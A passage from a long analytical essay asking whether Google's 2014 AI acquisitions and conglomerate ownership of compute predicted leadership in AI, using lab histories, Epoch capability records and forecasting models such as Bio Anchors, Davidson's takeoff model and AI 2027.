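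DeepMind's leaders also wanted legal independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out, as Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, and a legal structure like that of a non-profit. They believed a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, according to a copy of a Verge article on The Verge Today. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to the plan, and lawyers and bankers worked on it for three years, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Google ended the talks in April 2021.

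Hoffman's $1 billion pledge would have covered less than two years of DeepMind's losses at the 2019 rate. The lab's published accounts show a loss of £477 million that year, or about $600 million. Its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which might have bought less from an independent DeepMind. Google owned the lab and paid its bills, so the founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

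DeepMind's earlier protections also proved weak. It had insisted on an ethics board when it agreed to the sale. When the talks ended in 2021, the plan was for a board made up mostly of Google executives to review its work. Time magazine reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had also obtained a promise in 2014 that the military would never use their technology. In April 2026 Google made a deal that lets the Pentagon use its AI, and several employees said publicly they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). A forecaster should therefore give little weight to a promise of autonomy unless the lab can enforce it against its owner.

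### Google DeepMind after the merger

Google ran DeepMind and Google Brain as separate labs until April 2023, when it merged them into Google DeepMind. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had taken the company by surprise. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that one team backed by Google's computers would make faster progress. Hassabis became the merged lab's chief executive and Dean its chief scientist. The teams' first large joint project, a series of models that could handle several kinds of data, became Gemini.

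Hassabis also organised the researchers into "strike teams", a method from his years as a video-game developer, with each team sharing one codebase and working towards a set goal. TBPN Digest credits this with helping Gemini overtake OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years. The merger also gave the lab more computing power and ended the duplication between the two groups, so it is hard to tell how much the new management contributed.

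Google then brought the lab closer to its products. It moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind, and Google's *The AI opportunity* said this would get new models to users sooner and give researchers their feedback. In June 2025 DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also became Google's chief AI architect, with responsibility for AI products, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

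In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind to become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to Nolan (2026), *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Kavukcuoglu took over the lab and reports directly to Pichai, but does not have the title of chief executive. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on science and the future of general AI.

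*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some engineers said the barrier between Google DeepMind and its parent was breaking down and that power was moving from London to California. Google disputes this and says the lab keeps its research autonomy. The lab had a difficult year. Its next flagship model was months late, and in June it lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper, one of the inventors of the protein-folding program AlphaFold, to Anthropic.

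Secrecy has increased too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Publishing is less attractive to a lab when its discoveries go straight into products that compete with OpenAI's.

Dean left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three other prominent Google researchers joined him, including Quoc Le, who was first author on Google Brain's 2012 paper. Dean said that outside a public company the team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. Much as in X's spin-outs, it has a share of the profits but no control over the research.

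### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta has also moved from a protected lab to a product lab. In 2013 it set up a research group under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, which published much of its work. In 2025 it created Meta Superintelligence Labs to bring its AI research and products together, and put Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of Scale AI, in charge. LeCun resigned that November rather than report to Wang, according to NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role*. He had long doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI, so the reporting line may not have been his only reason.

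Wang's group has had its own disputes over products. The New York Times reported that Wang wanted to concentrate on catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, while two senior executives, Andrew Bosworth and Chris Cox, wanted to use Facebook and Instagram data to build products. In March 2026 Meta created an applied AI engineering division that reports to Bosworth. It has one team that builds tools and another that works on data and evaluations, with up to 50 employees per manager (The Decoder, *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*). Sources at Meta denied that this reduced Wang's role. His lab has continued to grow, and in November 2026 Meta bought it Conductor, an app that runs several AI programming agents at once (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*).

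Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own frontier models in product labs. Suleyman, who had tried to take DeepMind out of Google, now heads Microsoft's AI division, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Microsoft created the division in 2024 and placed its Copilot assistant, Bing search engine and Edge browser in it. In November 2025, Suleyman set up a "superintelligence" team within the division. Microsoft Research, the company's older laboratory, is separate from the division.

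In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Peter DeSantis, a veteran of its cloud business, in charge of chip design, quantum computing and the team that builds its Nova models. Amazon sells the models through that business. It also had a smaller laboratory for general AI in San Francisco, which David Luan led after leaving Adept.

### Can large companies sustain long research?

Conglomerates have the money to fund moonshot projects. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, argues that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists work on basic questions without worrying about revenue. AlphaFold supports his argument. It took years of work with no product in prospect, and it won Hassabis and Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

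Companies can become less willing to do research of this kind while still wanting the inventions it leads to. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that scientists at large companies in a range of industries published fewer and fewer papers between 1980 and 2006. The stock market also came to value companies' scientific research less, while the value of their patents held steady.

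Arora and his colleagues found that the decline in corporate research was associated with globalisation and with companies narrowing their range of businesses. Changes in publishing did not explain the decline, as they might have if companies had kept doing research but stopped publishing it. Nor had science become less useful to inventors.

The link with narrower businesses is a reason to expect conglomerates to do more research. Nobody can predict where a discovery will be useful, so a company with many businesses has a better chance of using it. Google Brain's work went into many of Google's products, while a company with only one product might have used very little of it. The study also ends in 2006, before X, Google Brain or DeepMind existed, and in AI the trend at first went the other way, with industry's share of authorship at leading conferences rising until 2020. The study shows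 that large companies can give up on science even when it remains useful, but not that today's AI companies are doing so.

More recent events suggest that large companies are becoming more selective about moonshots. Google disbanded the AlphaFold team in 2026 and moved some of its members to other work, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). Product work may have displaced science here, although the team had already solved much of its original problem and Isomorphic Labs continues to apply the results.

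A company under pressure to develop products may still work on general AI. In 2014 the likely uses of DeepMind's work were narrow, such as sorting photographs and choosing advertisements. Since ChatGPT, the most valuable AI product has been a general model, so Google now has a commercial interest in making Gemini more capable across many tasks. The pressure mainly reduces support for research that might matter later or in another field, such as LeCun's alternatives to language models. The conglomerates were supposed to be best placed to support this kind of work, and cutting back on it is a small loss only if today's methods are enough for advanced AI.

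A lab without a rich parent company can also raise money from investors. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and still raised far more than that, though it also began to test advertising. Hassabis told Axios at Davos that Google DeepMind felt no immediate pressure to make hasty decisions like that. But by August the lab's flagship model was late, several rivals were ahead, and Kavukcuoglu had taken over day-to-day leadership from Hassabis.

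## What became of the 2014 holdings: does ownership predict leadership?

Google's list of purchases in January 2014 can be read as a forecast that Google would keep the companies, combine them to build general AI and lead the field. Almost thirteen years later, Google has kept DeepMind but sold or closed the best-known robot makers. Since 2023 it has usually been behind OpenAI.

### The robot companies

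Andy Rubin left Google in October 2014, less than a year after the robot purchases became public. OODA Loop's *Inside Google’s 7-Year Mission to Give AI a Robot Body* excerpts the opening of an account by Hans Peter Brondmo, who joined X in January 2016 to help decide what to do with the staff and technology of nine robot companies, one more than the press had counted in 2013. Google had owned the robots for two years by then but had not settled on a purpose for them. Brondmo found people confused. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, offered guidance on occasional visits in their spare time.

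SoftBank agreed to buy Boston Dynamics in 2017, and Hyundai took control of it in 2021. Schaft won the Pentagon's trials for disaster robots in December 2013, but Google then withdrew it from the competition so that it could work on a commercial product, which never went on sale. SoftBank also planned to buy Schaft, but the sale was never completed, and Alphabet closed the company in 2018.

Much of what remained went into Everyday Robots, a project at Alphabet's X to build a robot that could learn ordinary chores. By late 2021, X had more than 100 prototypes sorting rubbish and wiping tables around its offices. Alphabet ended the project as a separate business in 2023. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) describes it as "scuttled", while *Everyday Robots*, a page by X, says it graduated to Google, because DeepMind's robotics group took over its technology.

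X's description is kinder, but partly right. Google's RT-1 model learned from about 130,000 recordings that 13 of these robots had made over 17 months. In the Open X-Embodiment project, the same type of robot gained skills from other laboratories' data. Brondmo argued that work on this scale needed more patience than venture capitalists have usually had. Alphabet supported the robot project for seven years and ended it about six months before announcing RT-2, the model that showed how much a robot could learn from text and pictures on the web.

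### Hinton's group and DeepMind

DNNresearch consisted of Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. In 2012 they had trained the network that persuaded computer vision researchers to adopt neural networks. They joined Google Brain, where Sutskever helped develop a way for neural networks to translate whole sentences. He left in 2015 to help found OpenAI, and Krizhevsky left in 2017. Hinton resigned in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

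| Holding | What happened to it | What Google's AI gained |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | Sold to SoftBank, then to Hyundai | Very little while Google owned it |
| Schaft | Closed in 2018 | Nothing publicly known |
| The six other robot firms of 2013 | Absorbed into Google's robotics group, then X | Staff and technology for later robot projects |
| Everyday Robots (started later, at X) | Ended as a business in 2023, technology merged into DeepMind's robotics work | Robots and recordings for RT-1 and RT-2 |
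| DNNresearch | Merged into Google Brain; all three members have left | Image recognition and early work on translation |
| DeepMind | Kept, and merged with Google Brain in 2023 | AlphaGo, AlphaFold and much of Gemini |

Google gained most from the two purchases that had almost no physical assets. DNNresearch had three people and DeepMind about fifty. These purchases were also the hardest to keep, because their value was in their employees, who could resign.

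### How the transformer left Google

In 2017 eight Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of today's leading models. It was Google's most important contribution to AI in this period, and it did not come from any of these purchases.

They were trying to improve translation. Most earlier programs read a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all the words at once, in a calculation called attention. For each word *i* it computes three lists of numbers: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It compares the query of one word with the key of another to decide how much weight the second should have in interpreting the first:

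*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of each query and key, and the sum runs over all the words, so the weights for any word add up to 1. The new description of word *i* is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. In "Anna cooled the soup because it was hot", a trained network can give "soup" a large weight when it processes "it". No comparison depends on the result of another, so a chip can do them all at once, and developers can train on far more text in the same time.

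Researchers in Montreal had published attention in 2014 as an addition to word-by-word programs. The Google team showed that a program could work without the word-by-word part. Their best model took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips (GPUs). Google could afford the researchers and all the earlier experiments, but many universities could have paid for the final run.

Google legally owned the invention but gave up control of it. It published the method and the code and, as far as is publicly known, has not enforced its patent against a rival.

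Google used the transformer, most visibly in its search engine from 2019, but OpenAI used it to greater effect. In 2018 OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next word in thousands of books, then trained ever larger models on more text. This led to GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had helped build a chatbot at Google by 2020, but the company would not release it. The Financial Times attributed such delays to Google having become a large bureaucracy that was slow to launch consumer products. Google also had more to lose than a start-up, because a chatbot that invented facts could damage its reputation, and a good one could take traffic from the search pages that carry its advertisements.

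All eight inventors of the transformer have left Google. One joined OpenAI and most of the others founded companies, including Cohere and Adept, the start-up whose researchers later went to Amazon. Shazeer left in 2021 to start Character.AI. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring him back with part of his team, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026. That month Nvidia hired the team of another start-up, Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, the first-named author of the transformer paper.

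Axios suggests that such researchers are valuable because they can judge which ideas to pursue, have run enormous experiments and attract other good scientists. When they leave, their employer keeps its code and patents but loses these advantages. A conglomerate's size can also be a disadvantage when it competes for the most sought-after people. OpenAI and Anthropic had a financial advantage in hiring because employees could hope for larger gains from companies about to list their shares than from those that had been listed for years.

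### A rival founded in response

Google's strength also helped to create its main competitor, OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", a comparison DeepMind's investor had applied to Google the year before. Altman hoped to recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world's benefit, and staff would receive start-up-like pay.

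OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, according to emails that Fortune (2024) reported. The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

More of the founders' emails appear in a post by OpenAI (2024). In February 2016 Musk wrote that, given DeepMind's resources, its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. Sutskever replied that AI still lacked key ideas, and that these came from top people, with large computer clusters playing a smaller part.

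Sutskever had changed his mind by 12 June 2017, the day Google's researchers posted the transformer paper. He now attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that a large cluster had once been useful mainly for running many experiments in parallel, which gave Google little advantage over a university. Several groups had recently made it possible to use hundreds of chips for a single experiment, so the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger.

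A month later he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. DeepMind allotted 50 to each researcher and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. He had also heard that Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's quotas. These are a rival's guesses and hearsay, but if they are roughly right, DeepMind could not freely use its parent company's computers. The figures would also have made Google a strong favourite, since Brain had more than 160 times as many GPUs as OpenAI, but OpenAI built GPT-3 within three years.

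OpenAI caught up with funding from another conglomerate, Microsoft. OpenAI's founders had concluded in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars. In 2019 they set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it a few months later. Google's lead in hardware was temporary because a competitor with a promising method could find someone else to pay for the computers.

The emails probably overstate how much Google mattered to the founders. OpenAI published this selection of emails during a lawsuit with Musk, to show that he had once wanted the company to make a profit. Altman also had reason to stress the danger from Google when asking for Musk's support, since Musk was known to worry about DeepMind. The founders had other motives, including safety and the chance to do open research. But Altman named Google in his first proposal, years before the lawsuit.

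### Which labs set the records

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests of AI models into one scale, which makes it possible to count how often each developer has taken the lead. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores on each test. In its simplest form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these quantities together and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

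A table from Epoch AI, with data to 1 September 2026, shows 18 records, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 and counting only the best model released on any one day.

| Developer | Owner | Records | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Independent lab | 13 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1, o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | Independent lab | 3 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Fable 5 |
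| Google DeepMind | Conglomerate | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba | Conglomerates | 0 | |

Conglomerates' own labs therefore set 2 of the 18 records. Both were Google's, and they gave it the lead for 39 days in total. Among the other conglomerates, Meta came closest in July 2024, when its largest Llama 3.1 model scored one point below the record. Musk's xAI, independent until SpaceX bought it in 2026, missed the record by 0.6 points with Grok 4.

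The total depends on how one counts, because Epoch keeps separate lists for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Google has 5 of the 23 entries across both lists. Its three extra entries are Gemini models that led the non-reasoning list after OpenAI's first reasoning models had already overtaken everything on it.

Epoch also re-estimates every score when new results arrive, so old records can appear or vanish. In an edition from mid-2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.0 against 161.3. By September it was slightly ahead, at 162.5 against 161.7. Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro in the earlier edition but is just behind it in the later one, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* now ranks the model second at its release. These changes move records between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both independent,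 so they do not affect the comparison with conglomerates. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and mid-2026, which is consistent with 18 records including GPT-4's.

Google's second record is more secure than its first. Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous best model by almost three points, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* still ranks it first as of its release. It now ranks 55th of 240, and the best score has risen to 173, so models have set further records since the September table.

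### How much the count proves

Google owned about 25% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. If each company's chance of winning a record had equaled its share of those chips, Google would have won an average of 4.5 of the 18 records. It would still have won two or fewer about one time in seven, so the count is weak evidence against this crude rule when applied to Google alone. The count is much stronger evidence against the bolder forecast that Google would usually lead. With an even chance at each record, Google would have won two or fewer only about once in 1,500 times. Both calculations exaggerate the evidence because they treat the records as independent, though some are related. GPT-5 Pro, for example, is an enhanced version of GPT-5.

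The rule does much worse for conglomerates as a group. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together owned about two-thirds of the world's AI chips, so the rule would have given them 12 of the 18 records.

But counting by who owned the chips would give almost the opposite result. GPT-4 trained on Microsoft's computers, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon's and Google's. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. No independent lab could have grown this fast without very large companies to rent from, and several of those companies also supplied the money. The independent labs' 16 records therefore show that a developer can lead without belonging to a conglomerate, but not that it can do so without relying on one.

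The starting date also favours OpenAI, because the count begins with one of its greatest successes. In 2016 Google's AlphaGo was probably the most impressive AI program in the world, and in 2022 Google's PaLM outperformed GPT-3 on most standard language tests. The index leaves out robotics and self-driving, and Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own fields. AlphaFold, for which two Google DeepMind researchers won a Nobel Prize, does not count towards Google's record on the index.

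Finally, Google in 2014 is a single case. People listed its holdings because it was already conspicuous, and the result could easily have been different. If Google had released its chatbot in 2020, the same purchases might now look like the basis of a long lead. A forecaster can learn from this case that a strong position does not guarantee leadership, but not how often such a position leads to it.

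### The two predictions of 2014

The prediction that Google would combine its holdings came true late and in a different form. Google sold its most advanced legged robots before it had a model that could make much use of them. When it combined robots with general AI in 2023, it used transformers trained on text and images, a type of model that did not exist when it bought the companies. Its newer models can coordinate several robots at once, as The Next Web reported, and Boston Dynamics now has access to them as a partner. General models came first, from text, and then made the robots more capable, whereas the 2014 argument was that eyes, arms and legs would help Google reach general AI.

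The prediction that Google would stall general AI by giving DeepMind's programmers other work was less accurate. DeepMind did some work for Google's products, such as cutting the energy used to cool its data centres, but it mostly chose its own research until 2023. Its years of research on board games and proteins may have delayed Google, because they left fewer people to work on language models. This did not delay the field, because Google published the transformer and OpenAI was free to build on it.

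Diversion better describes what happened in robotics. Schaft won a competition but closed without a product, and Boston Dynamics began selling its first commercial robot, the four-legged Spot, only after leaving Google. The teams might have achieved more elsewhere. But Rethink Robotics, a well-known American start-up that Google did not buy, also closed in 2018, so at least part of the trouble was that robots were hard to sell.

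One objection in the LessWrong thread was that others would replace any programmers Google took off general AI. Altman's email supports a stronger version, that Google's purchase of DeepMind left room for competitors and also gave some of them a reason to start.

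## Does concentration change when advanced AI is expected?

Many models of when advanced AI will arrive estimate how much compute it needs and when a developer will have that much. Concentrated ownership could move the date by changing how much compute the leading developer has. An owner can pool chips from several of its businesses in one AI project. A rich parent company can pay for a larger training run than anyone else could. Researchers at one company can avoid repeating each other's experiments, although they may share less with outsiders. A company can also slow its lab by assigning the lab's staff and chips to products, as one LessWrong commenter expected Google to do with DeepMind.

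The best-known forecasting models have no input for who owns AI-relevant capabilities, but they do have inputs for the leading project's budget or compute. Changing those inputs shows how much the forecast date of advanced AI would move if ownership affected either one.

### The largest affordable budget

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her report, known as "biological anchors", uses biology to estimate the computation needed. Her lowest estimate, about 10²⁸ operations, starts from what a human brain computes from birth to age 32. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, starts from the computation done by all nerve cells in evolutionary history.

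Three trends then determine what a project can afford, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years. For the third trend, willingness to spend, she assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this figure would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The resulting median date was 2052.

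Concentration would change this model's forecast if a very large company were willing to spend more than the limit of 1% of American GDP. That GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows by 3% a year, spending reaches the limit in about 2042. After that, the computation a project can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 a year. Raising the limit to 2% would double what a project could afford in 2052, which would make the median forecast a little over a year earlier.

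Cotra's uncertainty about how much computation is required matters far more. Her central estimates for training a network as powerful as the brain run from 10³² to 10³⁷ operations, depending on how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. If computation grows 2.5-fold each year, roughly her rate before the limit applies, it takes more than twelve years to go from the low estimate to the high one.

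Companies' combined spending on AI would already exceed Cotra's limit for a single training run if it all went to one project. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of American GDP. But that total is spread across many companies, which use the chips they buy to serve customers as well as to train models.

A lab can raise a large budget without a parent conglomerate. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the project. Lenders provided much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. This weakens the case that concentrated ownership raises the largest budget a lab can afford, although Google is still involved, supplying more than a gigawatt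 of the chips.

### The share that goes into the largest run

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He measured the gap in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, his best guess is that the second system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, and his median estimate is three years for the largest training run to grow by that much.

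In Davidson's model, the largest training run can grow because the world makes more chips or because one project gets a bigger share of them. The model also includes a "wake-up", when investors recognise what AI is worth and start to spend much more. A cash-rich conglomerate might recognise this before outside investors do and begin expanding early, though Anthropic's lenders seem to have recognised it already.

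In this model, effective compute grows 10,000 times in three years, or about 21.5 times a year, so it doubles in under three months. Doubling one project's share of the world's chips during this period would therefore save less than three months. Readers can try other assumptions by changing the inputs in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Later evidence suggests that both models went wrong mainly on algorithmic progress, not on ownership. Scott Alexander reviewed them in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using an analysis by John Crox. Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's data showed efficiency tripling each year. Mainly because of this, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.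 When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, its forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030, a larger shift than any plausible change in chip ownership would have produced.

### The leading developer's share in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which an American company automates AI research and builds superintelligence within three years. Its figures for computing power come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share of it to grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so the company's compute would grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

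The leader's share, using OpenAI as a proxy, rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. If its share had stayed at 5%, the company would have reached the same amount only after the world's stock quadrupled again, which takes 1.7 years at Dean's growth rate. This is the largest effect of concentration in any of these models.

Almost none of the growth in AI developers' shares of the world's compute comes from concentrated ownership of chips. Dean expected Google's share of the world's chips to fall from 21% to 18% and Microsoft's to rise from 13% to 18%. OpenAI gains because chip owners rent it more of their chips, and it buys only about 6% of the world's compute. Google's work on general AI grows from 6% to 16% of the world's compute despite its smaller share of chips, because Dean assumed that Google would raise the portion of its compute it gives to this work from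 30% to 90%.

The early part of the forecast was close. Dean put the leader's share at 9% for a training run lasting from July 2025 to February 2026, while Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is about 11%.

Even in this scenario, the share of the world's compute used to train the leader's models rises much less than the leader's total share. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

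| Model in the scenario | Training period | Leader's share of world compute | Portion used for training | World compute used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

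In Dean's forecast, the company moves chips from training to experiments, whose share of its compute rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027. Dean reasons that once AI does most of the research, there will be plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. The main benefit of holding a large share of AI chips would then be faster research, which a forecaster who looks only at the largest training run would miss.

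### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since replaced its timelines model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the new one, which predicts when AI will be able to do all the coding in the leading AI project and then how quickly it will take over the rest of the research. The forecast starts from time horizons, a measure by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

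The new model's median parameters give a date about five years later than the old model did. AI Futures Project attributes about one of those years to slower expected growth in the leading project's compute and staff. Another year comes from counting the compute that experiments need, which the old model left out. A company that pooled its chips might offset part of these two years. The other three years come from less AI help with research before coding is fully automated, and from revised parameters, mostly about time horizons.

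One technical parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, has a much larger effect. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing it could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In a sensitivity analysis, METR found that the date depended most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly automation follows from greater capability, while the other parameters had modest effects.

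### A rule of thumb

All these models imply a simple rule for converting a share of compute into time. Suppose that capability depends on the leading developer's compute, which grows by a factor *g* each year. Raising the developer's share of the world's compute from *s*₁ to *s*₂ multiplies its compute by *s*₂/*s*₁. Ordinary growth would take *T* years to do the same, where

*g*^*T* = *s*₂/*s*₁, and therefore *T* = ln(*s*₂/*s*₁) / ln(*g*).

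OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, doubling the leader's share of compute would let it reach a given amount of compute half a year earlier (ln(2)/ln(4)).

Epoch's May newsletter put Google's chips in operation at roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, and DeepMind used about 1.6 million of them. Pooling them all for DeepMind would multiply its compute by 2.5 and gain ln(2.5)/ln(4) ≈ 0.66 years, or eight months. With Epoch's later estimate of 3.42 million in operation, the gain would be just under seven months.

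A large share of compute is less of an advantage when compute grows quickly, because a developer that waits will soon have as much as the leader has now.

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Gain from doubling the share | Gain from 2.5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Recent growth in compute and algorithms together | 3.5 months | 4.6 months |
| 4 | OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025 | 6 months | 8 months |
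| 3 | The world's AI compute in 2025 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 2.25 | Dean's forecast for the world's compute | 10 months | 14 months |
| 1.5 | An illustrative slowdown | 21 months | 27 months |

These gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Model's developers, gave a median of mid-2032 for automated coding, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085, a span of 57 years. For someone confident that advanced AI is two years away, though, a gain of eight months is a third of the remaining time.

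### Does capability follow compute?

The formula assumes that a given multiple of compute always produces the same amount of progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, offers some evidence for this. It compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use much the same methods, which makes the effect of training compute easier to isolate. Multiplying compute by ten multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor, whatever the starting point. This relationship, close to a straight line on a log-log plot, was the same in both families. But both families date from 2024, and the relationship may differ in newer models that developers train heavily by trial and error.

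The gain also depends on where better algorithms come from. If they arrive at the same pace however many chips the leader has, the first row of the table applies and doubling the share saves only three and a half months. If the leader discovers them by running experiments on its own chips, extra compute speeds up this work too, and the gain can approach six months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's theory supports an answer closer to six months, because in it halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

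The same reasoning applies to bringing researchers together. In the AI Futures Model, software efficiency *S* improves according to

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) × *R*,

where *R* is research effort and β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Solving the equation shows that *S*^β is proportional to the total research done so far. If research effort grows by a factor *h* each year, a merger that doubles it will eventually double that total, which would otherwise have taken ln(2)/ln(*h*) years. β cancels out. It strongly affects when automation arrives, but it does not affect how much time a merger eventually saves.

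At *h* = 4 the eventual saving is again six months. It builds up gradually, because the merger doesn't double the research the labs had already done. After one year it is ln(2 − ¼)/ln(4) years, or just under five months.

This is an upper limit for two labs of equal size, since it assumes that neither would otherwise have learned anything from the other. In practice, researchers publish, change jobs and figure out how rival products work. If each lab already picks up half of the other's useful results, a merger raises the research available to it by only a third, and the saving falls to two and a half months. Other labs may lose more time than that if the merged lab publishes less. OpenAI built GPT-3 on a method that Google published in 2017, so secrecy at Google might have delayed the whole field.

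### Where the extra chips come from

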